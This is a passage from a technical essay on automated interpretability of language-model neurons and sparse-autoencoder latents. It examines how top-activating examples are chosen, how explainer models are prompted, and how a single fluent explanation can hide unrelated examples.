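# Measuring the coherence of automatically generated explanations of neuron activity

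## Neurons, their top-activating examples, and what coherence means

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what happens inside another. Usually, researchers pick a single component of a network, gather the texts on which it is most active, and ask a second language model to summarise what those texts have in common. The result is a short phrase, such as "references to pets". People tend to treat this phrase as the component's meaning, but on its own it is weak evidence that the component responds to one concept, because a capable language model can produce a fluent phrase for almost any set of texts, even texts with very little in common. Researchers who want better evidence have to examine the texts as well.

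### Neurons and their activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers for every token. A neuron is one fixed position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. The model computes the activation by taking a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, adding a constant, and applying a simple non-linear function, which in the original design replaces negative results with zero.

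Training sets a model's weights, but nobody assigns meanings to its neurons, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each neuron responds to. They run the model over a corpus (a large collection of text), record the neuron's activation on every token, and sort the excerpts by their highest activation. The excerpts at the top of the list are the neuron's top-activating examples. Part of such a list for an invented neuron might look like this, with the token that activates it most in bold.

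| Excerpt | Highest activation |
|---|---|
| the vet said the **puppy** would walk again | 9.1 |
| a **kitten** asleep in the laundry basket | 8.7 |
| who feeds your **hamster** when you travel? | 8.2 |
| our old **terrier** hates the postman | 7.9 |
| a **wolf** crossed the ridge before dawn | 0.4 |
| the committee approved the **budget** | 0.0 |

Most people would guess that this neuron responds to pets. It barely activates on the wolf, which supports the guess because a wolf is an animal but not a pet.

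Real neurons are rarely this simple. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts, like this one, is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

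The best-known explanation of why polysemantic neurons arise is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network may do better by representing more concepts than it has neurons. The concepts then cannot each have their own neuron, by the pigeonhole principle, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes. The network can still give each concept a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Directions that are not exactly at right angles interfere, so one active concept looks like faint activity in others. This interference does little harm when concepts are sparse, because two of them are rarely active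 together. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 90% sparsity it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. If the pentagon is rotated so that one corner lies on the horizontal axis, the vertical coordinate is 0.95 for one concept and 0.59 for its neighbour. A neuron corresponding to the vertical axis would be strongly activated by both concepts.

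Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common concepts that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron activates on one concept only, the network predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it activates on two concepts, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. Whatever the cause, a polysemantic neuron's list of top-activating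 examples may mix several concepts.

One response is to stop explaining neurons and look for better directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few out of many learned directions:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *x* is the layer's list of activations on one token, *b* is a constant, each *d* is a learned direction, and each *f* is the strength of that direction on this token. Training penalises combinations that use many directions at once, so nearly all the *f*s are zero on any given token. Each learned direction is a latent, and its *f* is its activation. Many papers call latents "features", a word they also use for the concepts themselves. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Like a neuron, a latent has an activation on every token,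 so it also has top-activating examples, and researchers explain it in the same way. Below, "unit" means either a neuron or a latent.

### The procedure of 2023

For years researchers inspected neurons by hand, which does not scale to networks with billions of parameters. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this work in the OpenAI paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They first collected the texts on which a neuron activates most. They then gave these texts, with the activations marked, to GPT-4, which wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Finally, GPT-4 used the explanation to guess the neuron's activations on a set of texts without seeing the true values, and the researchers scored the explanation by how close the guesses were. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), calls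 the model being explained the subject, the model that writes the explanation the explainer, and the model that guesses the activations the simulator. The subject here was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is far smaller than GPT-4.

OpenAI released an explanation and a score for each of the subject model's 307,200 neurons, and reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. A little over 1,000, or about one in 300, reached 0.8, the level at which an explanation accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on its top examples, by GPT-4's scoring. OpenAI also listed reasons why a short explanation might be impossible: a neuron may be highly polysemantic, or may represent a single concept that people have no word for.

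The explanations read smoothly, but some are too broad. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one that describes a neuron as activating on references to "movies, characters, and entertainment". The phrase sounds like a concept, but it would fit many unrelated excerpts, including film reviews, celebrity gossip, most novels and much sports coverage. The team noticed the problem early, and the paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao, one of its authors, with having "first noticed explanations were overly broad".

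*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same three steps to SAE latents with an openly available explainer, and put the cost of explaining a million latents at 200 dollars. Nobody is going to compare a million explanations with their examples, so most of the checking will have to be automatic too. It therefore matters exactly what the check is for.

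### What makes a set of examples coherent

Any two texts have something in common, so a property shared by a set of excerpts is worth noticing only if most other text lacks it. The four pet excerpts in the table are in the same language, are roughly the same length and all mention a living thing, but the same is true of countless excerpts unrelated to pets.

To make this more exact, let *c* be the share of the examples that a description fits, and *b* the share of the rest of the corpus that it fits. "English prose" has a *c* of 1 on the four pet excerpts, but in an English corpus its *b* is also close to 1. "Injured puppies" has a *b* near 0 but fits only one of the four excerpts. "Pets" fits all four and little else. A set of examples is coherent, at a stated level of detail, if a single description at that level has a *c* near 1 and a *b* near 0. Coherence comes in degrees, since a description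 may fit eighteen examples out of twenty.

Without the word "single", every set would pass, because one can always write a list with one item per excerpt, such as "injured puppies, or sleeping kittens", and so on. The list fits all four excerpts and almost nothing else, and the same method works on four excerpts drawn at random. So the description has to name one concept, but it is hard to say what one concept is. Elhage and colleagues observe that *cat* and *car* look like two features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of them, but they admit that they have no definition they trust to make this distinction. They considered defining features as the properties that people understand, but objected that a network might discover something real that nobody understands yet. They leaned instead towards the properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron,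 a definition they concede is slightly circular. *NeuronScope* (2026) avoids forcing a single phrase in practice by splitting a polysemantic neuron's top texts into groups and seeking a separate explanation for each. But a person or model still has to decide where one group stops and the next begins. Coherence therefore depends in part on a judgement about what counts as one concept, which a formula in *b* and *c* cannot replace.

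There is also no natural level of detail at which to judge coherence. Suppose a unit activates on a question mark, a comma and a full stop in three excerpts. The excerpts are coherent if the level is "punctuation" and incoherent if it is "which punctuation mark". The network's latents don't settle which level is right, because they 
change with the size of the SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the punctuation example to illustrate feature splitting, in which one broad latent splits into several narrow ones as the SAE grows. Bricken and colleagues observed this with base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann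 and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions that a first one had learned. The first SAE's latents could often be broken down into combinations of simpler ones, so even the narrow latents of a large SAE are not basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task. A researcher judging coherence likewise has to choose a level and state it, preferably before looking at the examples. Otherwise the researcher can keep broadening the category from "terriers" to "pets" to "animals" to "living things" until the set is coherent, and forget that *b* increased at every step.

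Of the three base64 latents in the middle-sized SAE, one preferred letters and one preferred digits. The third followed no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings in its top examples and found ordinary text. The examples were coherent, but only a judge who thought to decode them could have known that. Barez and colleagues allow for such cases by defining a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not it has a natural description in human language. So when a judge finds no pattern in a set of examples, the set may be incoherent, or the judge may be unable to see the pattern.

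### Three questions to keep apart

With coherence defined, an explanation of a unit raises three separate questions:

- Do the examples belong together? This is coherence, and it concerns the examples alone. One can ask it before anybody has written an explanation.
- Does the explanation fit the examples? That is, does it correctly describe what the unit activates on in them?
- Does the explanation predict the unit on new text? This is predictive accuracy: how well the explanation lets a judge (a person or a language model) tell where, or how strongly, the unit activates in texts that the explainer never saw.

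It is tempting to assume that the answers go together. They can come apart in every possible way, as the invented cases below show.

| Examples belong together? | Explanation fits them? | Predicts new text? | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Every example mentions a pet, and the explanation is "pets". At lower strengths the unit activates mostly on kitchen furniture. |
| Yes | No | No | Every example mentions a pet. Two of them also mention a vet, and the explainer writes "medical treatment". |
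| Yes | No | Yes | The unit activates on the greeting at the top of a letter, and the explanation is "sign-offs in letters". A judge who only has to pick out the right texts still does well, because letters with a greeting usually have a sign-off. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The examples are chess openings, soup recipes and Portuguese surnames. The explanation lists all three, and the unit activates on little else. |
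| No | Yes | No | The examples are the same, but the explanation is "specific terms from human culture", which is true of them and of much of the corpus. |
| No | No | Yes | The very highest activations fall on a few garbled web pages with nothing in common. A researcher with a wider sample writes "French text", which describes none of those pages but does describe nearly everything else that activates the unit. |

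Some of these have real counterparts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) selected the most useful latent for each of a set of classification tasks and had a language model explain it. Some explanations matched the task: a latent that helped to tell whether a historical figure was male had the explanation "references to female individuals". Others were incorrect, even though the latents were useful for their tasks. The soup-and-chess unit with the accurate list closely resembles the neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. "Specific terms from human culture" is only a little vaguer than some phrases that researchers have published.

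Most published evaluations report only predictive accuracy. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object that such a score conflates the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the latent. They also reject the assumption that an interpretable latent must have a meaning that can be stated briefly. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its pattern intuitively and tell activating texts from others. Their objection to accuracy scores seems right, and it matters most when scores are low, as they usually are. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts about a concept and on no others. It found high error rates even for the GPT-2 XL explanations in which GPT-4 had the most confidence. The errors could arise because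 the neuron's top examples had nothing in common, because the explainer misread coherent examples, or because the examples were a poor guide to the neuron's weaker activations. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a better explainer would fix only the second.

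## Choosing the examples and prompting a model to explain them

To produce an explanation, researchers choose which texts to search, which excerpts to take from them, how to display the activations, what to ask the explainer for, and which of several answers to keep. Any of these choices can change the explanation even when the unit stays the same.

### The corpus and the usual settings

The settings of Bills and colleagues at OpenAI are the best known, but accounts of them conflict. Atkinson and Feucht write in their course notes that the team ran the model on 50,000 texts and used the top 20. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, who modified OpenAI's published code for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), instead give 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, of which GPT-4 saw the top five. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), a reanalysis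 of OpenAI's data, also gives five. Atkinson and Feucht probably mixed up OpenAI's work with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which matches their figures. For that paper, the researchers took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, kept the 20 on which a latent activated most, and showed GPT-4 five of them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still used the 50,000-line protocol.

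Later projects searched more text. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a web corpus. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a project of the research lab Transluce, combined a large set of chat conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text. The team used both because they were studying Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model trained on web text.

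| | Text searched | Length of an excerpt | Excerpts shown | Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | 60,000 excerpts | 64 tokens | top 5 | GPT-4 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | 50,000 fragments | 64 tokens | 5 of the top 20 | GPT-4 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 10 million tokens | 32 tokens | 40, from the whole range of activations | Llama 3.1 70B |
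| Choi and colleagues | chats and 10 billion tokens of web text | up to 95 tokens | 10 to 20 of the top | GPT-4o-mini, later fine-tuned |

A small corpus may contain no example of a rare concept. Paulo and colleagues used an SAE with 131,000 latents per layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. On their corpus of 10 million tokens, 15% of these latents never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. This was partly because they fed the model only 256 tokens at a time. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% of the latents never activated. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated, even at 256 tokens. For the latents that did activate, the choice of corpus hardly affected the explanations' scores.

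The size of the corpus also changes what "top-activating" means. A latent that activates on one token in a thousand will activate 10,000 times in 10 million tokens, so its top 20 examples are the highest 0.2% of its activations. In 10 billion tokens it will activate 10 million times, and the top 20 are the highest 0.0002%. The larger corpus supplies stronger examples, but they cover a much smaller part of what the latent does.

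### Which excerpts to show

Researchers can show the explainer the top-activating examples, a random sample of all the excerpts that activate the unit, or a fixed number of excerpts from each decile of its activations.

Top examples have the clearest signal. Under superposition, a faint activation may be only interference from another concept, so an explainer given many faint activations may be explaining noise. Consistent with this, *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that adding tokens with lower activations reduced the explanations' scores in OpenAI's experiments. But a unit's moderate activations may also be important. Choi and colleagues, who used only top examples, sometimes found that a behaviour they wanted to understand depended on activations well below the top, which their descriptions might not cover.

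Paulo and colleagues compared the three rules on more than 500 latents. They tested each explanation on 100 activating excerpts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. In the detection test, a judge used the explanation to pick out the activating excerpts. In the fuzzing test, the judge decided whether the tokens highlighted in an excerpt were the ones that activated the latent. Random guessing would score 0.5 on either test.

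| Excerpts shown to the explainer | Median detection accuracy | Median fuzzing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random activating examples | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Examples from every decile | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Explanations written from top examples were more specific. They were better at ruling out non-activating text but missed more of the excerpts that activate the latent weakly. The differences between the medians are small compared with the variation between latents, since the middle half of the fuzzing scores for top examples ranges from 0.64 to 0.83.

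This result seems to contradict OpenAI's, but the two teams scored their explanations on different texts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* points out that OpenAI's scores came from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. An explanation that covers only the strongest activations loses little of its score on such a set. Paulo and colleagues likewise say that their own finding would have disappeared if they had scored only on the most strongly activating examples.

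Two latents in their appendix show how much the rule for choosing examples can matter in individual cases. Given the top examples of one latent, the explainer described a buffer, something that "separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". Given examples from across the whole range, it described buffers, zones and cushions, or else the words "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", as in the television series. The wider description scored 0.93 in detection and the narrower one 0.74, but the wider one is a list of unrelated meanings. The latent may simply respond to words that begin with "buff". That would be one concept at the level of spelling, but it does not appear in either explanation.

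With the other latent, wider sampling made the explanation much worse. The explanation from the top examples was "descriptions of food or events where food is involved", which had an accuracy of 0.89 in both tests. The explanation from the wider sample was about tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", and it scored 0.54 in detection. That description would fit most English text, so in the terms used earlier its *b* is close to 1.

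The scores suggest that the food latent's weaker activations were also related to food. With the food explanation, the judge had an accuracy of 0.89 on 200 excerpts, or 22 errors. Even if every error was on an activating excerpt, the judge matched 78 of the 100 activating excerpts, drawn from all deciles, to the explanation. Most of the wider sample was therefore probably about food too, but the explainer did not identify the theme, so a vague explanation does not prove that the examples were incoherent.

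### How many excerpts, and how long

More excerpts help up to a point. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, median detection accuracy rose from 0.71 with 10 excerpts to 0.74 with 40, then fell to 0.73 with 60. OpenAI likewise found little benefit in using more than five top examples, although its prompt format left little room for more. Lee and colleagues found that the prompt averaged 2,338 tokens, and most of the models they used could read only about 4,096.

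Paulo and colleagues found that excerpt length made no significant difference to the scores they measured, but they expected 32 tokens to be too few for latents that respond to something spread over a longer passage. For example, if a latent responds to the second half of a contradiction and the first half is a page earlier, no explainer can work this out from 32 tokens. The excerpts will seem unrelated, although they would be coherent at full length. Longer excerpts leave room for fewer examples or need a more powerful and expensive explainer. Paulo and colleagues left these long-range latents to future work.

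### How to show the activations

OpenAI's prompt printed each token on its own line, followed by a tab and its activation. This format keeps all the numbers but breaks up the text. Lee and colleagues tried simpler formats. In one, they put square brackets around the highly activating tokens. In another, they left the excerpt intact and listed those tokens after it, which cut the average prompt to 959 tokens.

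With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the simpler formats also gave better explanations. Five of the researchers rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them. The average rating was 3.5 for OpenAI's format and 4.3 for the list. With GPT-4 as the explainer, both averaged about 4.4, and no format was significantly better than the others.

The web page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* includes an example of a mistake by GPT-3.5, the weaker explainer. Given one neuron's examples in OpenAI's format, GPT-3.5 wrote "words related to financial markets and economic conditions". Given the list, it wrote that the neuron responds to prepositions, specifically "to". Raters scored the first explanation 1.4 and the second 4.8. In the first, GPT-3.5 had apparently described the topic of the excerpts and overlooked the token on which the neuron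 activated.

Most later pipelines highlight tokens. Choi and colleagues put double braces around tokens above a threshold, which they adjusted so that the explainer always received at least three highlighted tokens. With GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, this format scored better than OpenAI's pairs. Paulo and colleagues highlight the active tokens and list their strengths after the excerpt. Leaving out the strengths lowered median accuracy by only 0.01, so the positions of the activations seem to help the explainer much more than their strengths.

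### What to ask for

The prompt of Paulo and colleagues is typical. Here it is in paraphrase, with invented excerpts:

> You are a careful researcher looking for patterns in language. In the excerpts below, the important words stand between double angle brackets, and after each excerpt you will find those words again with a number for their importance. Describe what the excerpts have in common. Keep it short. You may pass over excerpts that tell you nothing. Summarise the pattern instead of giving examples of the important words. Do not mention the brackets, and do not list several possible explanations. Put your explanation on the last line.
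>
> 1. the vet said the <<puppy>> would walk again (puppy, 10)
> 2. a <<kitten>> asleep in the laundry basket (kitten, 9)
> 3. who feeds your <<hamster>> when you travel? (hamster, 9)
> 4. our old <<terrier>> hates the postman (terrier, 8)

The real prompt also contains worked examples, one of which pairs excerpts such as "over the moon" with an explanation about common idioms. For the four excerpts above, an explainer might return "nouns for household pets".

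Each instruction has a practical purpose. Paulo and colleagues consider short explanations more useful, and a list of alternatives would be hard to score. But together the instructions push the explainer to report a single pattern even when there isn't one. It is allowed to ignore excerpts that do not fit and must not list several patterns, and the prompt does not include "no common pattern" as an acceptable answer.

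Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of latents in open models, has moved further towards short answers. For *np_token-act-pair-logits*, it changed OpenAI's prompt in May 2025 to tell the explainer to be more concise and to leave out openings such as "phrases related to". With a newer prompt, *np_acts-logits-general*, the site recently published one explainer's working notes in place of its explanation, apparently by accident. The notes include a limit of 3 to 20 words and a rule against listing tokens. The highlighted words included "Lookout", "something", "locked", "time" and "DIAG". The explainer, a small Google model, wrote that they were diverse but kept trying to unify them with formulas such as "key_word + expected_continuation", which fits almost any word in any text.

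Both prompts also include the unit's top logits, the output tokens that the unit most directly makes more likely. These can help explain units that mainly affect the output. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in the texts that activate it. But including top logits makes it harder to tell whether an explanation describes the activating texts or the output tokens. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, an attempt to copy an explainer used by the AI company Anthropic, produced the explanation "TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions". The reference to captions is based at least partly on the output tokens. Judging whether an explanation fits the examples therefore involves checking whether the explainer was given anything else.

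The choice of explainer also matters. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 70B with the 8B version, median detection accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.70. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.75 and human explainers 0.74, so the larger models matched human explainers on this measure. Explainers still disagree a good deal about individual latents, which these medians don't show. In Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, which uses OpenAI's original format, GPT-4o-mini described one latent of a small Google model as responding to discussions of economic agreements or negotiations. GPT-4o described the same latent as "names of places or locations". The site shows both descriptions beside an excerpt from a citation of the journal *Science of the Total Environment*.

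### Choosing among several candidates

Because explainers are inconsistent, a researcher can ask for several explanations and keep the one that best predicts the unit's activations. Choi and colleagues built their method around this. To get different candidates, they varied the worked example and the number of excerpts in the prompt, from 10 to 20. They scored each candidate by the correlation between a simulator's guesses and the neuron's true activations on new excerpts.

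One neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows what this can achieve. Its examples included a legal notice in capitals, a passage of Russian, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. The explainer produced five candidates:

| Candidate explanation, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
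| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

All five read like explanations, but only the one about word fragments predicts the neuron's activity well, because the examples share spelling rather than subject matter. A researcher who had asked the model only once might easily have received "terms from technical information or official documents" and concluded that the neuron was too vague to explain.

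The average score of the best candidate explanation rises quickly over the first few attempts and then more slowly, following a power law. Diversity among the candidates seems to matter. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, as did giving it more worked examples, and Choi and colleagues suspect that both made the candidates more alike. Paulo and colleagues, who asked for one explanation per latent, found that step-by-step reasoning made little difference to quality and took much longer.

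Choosing the highest-scoring explanation biases the score upward, since with enough candidates one of them will do well partly by luck. Choi and colleagues therefore tested 100 of the selected descriptions on a further set of texts, where the scores were only 0.04 lower on average. The selection also depends on the scoring texts. Theirs were 20 top-activating excerpts and five random ones for each neuron, so the method selects explanations of strong activations. It does not reward explanations for describing a single concept, so an accurate list like the one of chess openings, soup recipes and surnames would score higher than a vague phrase. *NeuronScope* selects the best-scoring explanation in much the same way, but for each group of examples separately.

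### Explainers trained for the task

Generating dozens of candidate explanations for every neuron takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues trained an explainer to write good ones more often. They generated 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons with GPT-4o-mini, kept the best, and fine-tuned the same model to produce those explanations from the examples. The fine-tuned model did as well with 50 attempts as the original did with about 150. They then used it to describe all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generating 25 candidates for each description. Because these neurons can take both positive and negative values, each received one description for its highest activations and one for its lowest.

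On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for those of a human expert who could also test descriptions on the simulator. The simulator had been trained on automatically written descriptions, which might have favoured the automatic ones. With a simulator that had no such training, both scores were lower, but the automatic descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 against 0.34.

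The total cost, including scoring, was about 4.6 cents per neuron. Paulo and colleagues quote 200 dollars per million latents, or 0.02 cents per latent, which covers one explanation but no scoring. EleutherAI, the research group behind their pipeline, estimated that explaining 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost 1,300 dollars with a Llama model, compared with about 200,000 dollars with earlier methods.

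A more recent approach gives the explainer the latent's direction instead of excerpts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted this direction into a language model where the representation of a word would normally go, and asked what kind of text activates the latent. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer with the labels that Neuronpedia had published for its own latents, then tested it on 1,550 held-out latents.

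A judge model scored each answer against the published label on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.76. Copying the label of the most similar latent in the training set gave 0.59, and the model scored 0.40 without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size from another family, reached 0.70 after the same training, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.74 at best. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. The advantage seems to extend to closely related models, since Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B.

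These results are harder to use for judging whether a latent is coherent. Agreement with Neuronpedia's labels shows that the model has learned to write such labels, but reproducing a label counts as a success even if the label gives one name to a mixed set of examples. Li and colleagues also scored the answers with a simulator, which does not depend on the labels being right. The correlation between simulated and true activations averaged 0.45 for the trained model's answers and 0.43 for the published labels. An explainer of this kind is not given the examples, so its answer cannot show whether they have anything in common, and a researcher who wants to check still has to collect them.

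## How one summary can hide unrelated or contradictory examples

After collecting the examples, the researcher has to compare them with the explanation. A fluent explanation makes this harder because it leads the researcher to read the examples as alike. Someone who has just read "everyday activities" will tend to see an excerpt about bread and an excerpt about tennis as two cases of the same thing.

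### Four ways to summarise a mixed set

Suppose that an invented unit has these ten top-activating examples, with the token that activates it most in bold.

| | Excerpt |
|---|---|
| 1 | knead the **dough** for 10 minutes |
| 2 | brush the **pastry** with 1 beaten egg |
| 3 | sift 200 grams of **flour** into a bowl |
| 4 | leave the **loaf** to cool for 1 hour |
| 5 | stir the **yeast** into 2 cups of warm water |
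| 6 | roll out the **crust** until it is 3 millimetres thick |
| 7 | she lost her **serve** at 4–3 |
| 8 | a **backhand** down the line won the set 6–4 |
| 9 | the **tenant** must give 30 days' notice |
| 10 | the **landlord** may keep 2 months' rent |

Six excerpts are about baking, two about tennis and two about renting a home. An explainer that must summarize them in a short phrase can still do so in at least four ways. For each phrase, the table below gives *c*, the share of the examples it fits, and *b*, the share of the rest of the corpus it fits.

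| Explanation | What the explainer did | *c* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Terms from everyday activities" | Chose a category broad enough for everything | 1 | High |
| "Baking" | Described the majority and dropped the rest | 0.6 | Near 0 |
| "Baking, tennis or renting a home" | Joined unrelated items | 1 | Near 0 |
| "Passages that give a number" | Named an incidental shared feature | 1 | Moderate |

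The explanation "Terms from everyday activities" passes any check that looks only at the ten examples, because it is true of all of them. The problem appears when it is applied to other text, because it also fits a nurse reading a chart and a man parking outside a bank. On Neuronpedia, where visitors can comment on explanations and propose their own, one user objected that "Historical" was too broad for a direction that activates on Greek and Persian figures. Another user described the top-scoring explanation of a unit as "accurate by overgeneralizing".

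A broad category can hide a coherent set too. *NeuronScope* compares two descriptions of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. According to the first, from an existing method, the neuron responds to the names of certain American cities, listed as Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono. All eight are college towns. The second, from *NeuronScope*'s own method, has three parts: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. The paper presents these as three meanings, but each includes the one before it, and the broadest covers cities like Paris as well as college towns.

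"Baking" has the opposite fault. It is specific and correctly describes the first few excerpts, so a reader who checks only those will not see a problem. A reader has to check whether each of the ten excerpts fits to find that *c* is 0.6.

A summary can hide unrelated examples even when the method is designed to prevent it. *NeuronScope* has GPT-4o write several raw explanations of a neuron, splits them into single conditions, groups similar conditions and refines one explanation for each group. For one neuron, the first raw explanation was about calculation, with words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". The second was about the beginnings of lines in computer code, and the third about incomplete or faulty code. The method ended with six explanations, all about code or its symbols, and none mentions calculation. The calculation pattern may have been spurious, but a reader who sees only the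 final six explanations cannot tell that GPT-4o proposed it.

"Baking, tennis or renting a home" is the easiest of the four to recognize as a list of separate things. Lists are harder to spot when each item is linked to the next. One Neuronpedia user's explanation reads "'Bear' as a verb and a noun, and other strong creatures". The verb and the noun share a spelling, and the animal is strong like the other creatures, but the verb has nothing in common with a lion, so no single concept covers all the items.

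The summary "passages that give a number" is true of all ten excerpts, but for unrelated reasons. Recipes give quantities, tennis reports give scores and leases give notice periods. None of the highlighted tokens is a number, which suggests that the unit may be responding to something else. A better check is to remove the numbers and run the model again. If the unit still activates on "knead the dough for a while", the numbers were incidental.

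Something similar happened on Neuronpedia, where a user looking at a neuron that seemed to respond to sport noticed that all of its excerpts contained a number, even those unrelated to sport. The user wondered whether the neuron responded to words near numbers, which are common in sports reports. Another comment, apparently about the same neuron, returned to the sport explanation but called the remaining excerpts "a real head-scratcher".

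### How the prompt encourages a single pattern

A capable model could easily see that the ten excerpts fall into three groups, but whether it writes this down depends a good deal on the prompt. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) print the full prompt they gave to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tell Gemini to describe "what the common pattern is", which presupposes that there is one. Later in the prompt, they more carefully ask for a description "if a recurring pattern or theme emerges", but they do not tell Gemini what to write if none emerges.

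The wording of the instructions influences which summary an explainer writes. Kopf and colleagues ask for "overarching concepts", which encourages a broad category. If the instructions allow the explainer to skip uninformative excerpts, it can choose baking as the summary and ignore the excerpts about tennis and renting. If they forbid alternative explanations, the explainer can't join topics with an explicit "or", but it can still combine three topics in one noun phrase.

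In their prompt, Kopf and colleagues also tell the explainer not to list the highlighted words or quote from the texts. This makes sense for a unit that responds to a topic, because a list of words would explain it poorly. But some units respond to one particular word in otherwise unrelated passages. If the explainer can't quote that word, it is likely to describe something else the passages share, which will probably be incidental.

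An explainer may write an explanation even after finding no pattern in the examples. EleutherAI had a Llama 3 explainer reason step by step about a latent that activates on a dense set of unrelated tokens. In its working notes, the explainer described these tokens as mostly function words and punctuation, and wrote that the tokens before them "have nothing in common". But the procedure still ended with writing an explanation. The explainer had also received the latent's top logits, forms of "she" and "her", and it revised its explanation to include them. EleutherAI considers the revision correct because this latent does make female pronouns more likely. It would be wrong as a description of the examples, though, and someone who read only the final explanation would not learn that the explainer had found no pattern in the texts.

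*NeuronScope* handles this better at the first stage. Its opening prompt uses the plural "features" for what to find in the excerpts, and the method keeps every plausible cue to sort out in later stages. However, the prompt's wording still presupposes that there is something to find.

### Do language models admit that there is nothing to summarise?

One remedy is to say in the prompt that "no common pattern" is an acceptable answer. This would help only if explainers gave that answer when the examples had no common pattern. The most relevant evidence comes from summarising ordinary documents.

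In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested five language models on sets of two to ten news articles or conversations. The documents came from an existing collection with a record of every point in each one, so the researchers could use GPT-4o-mini to check automatically whether each point in a summary was correct.

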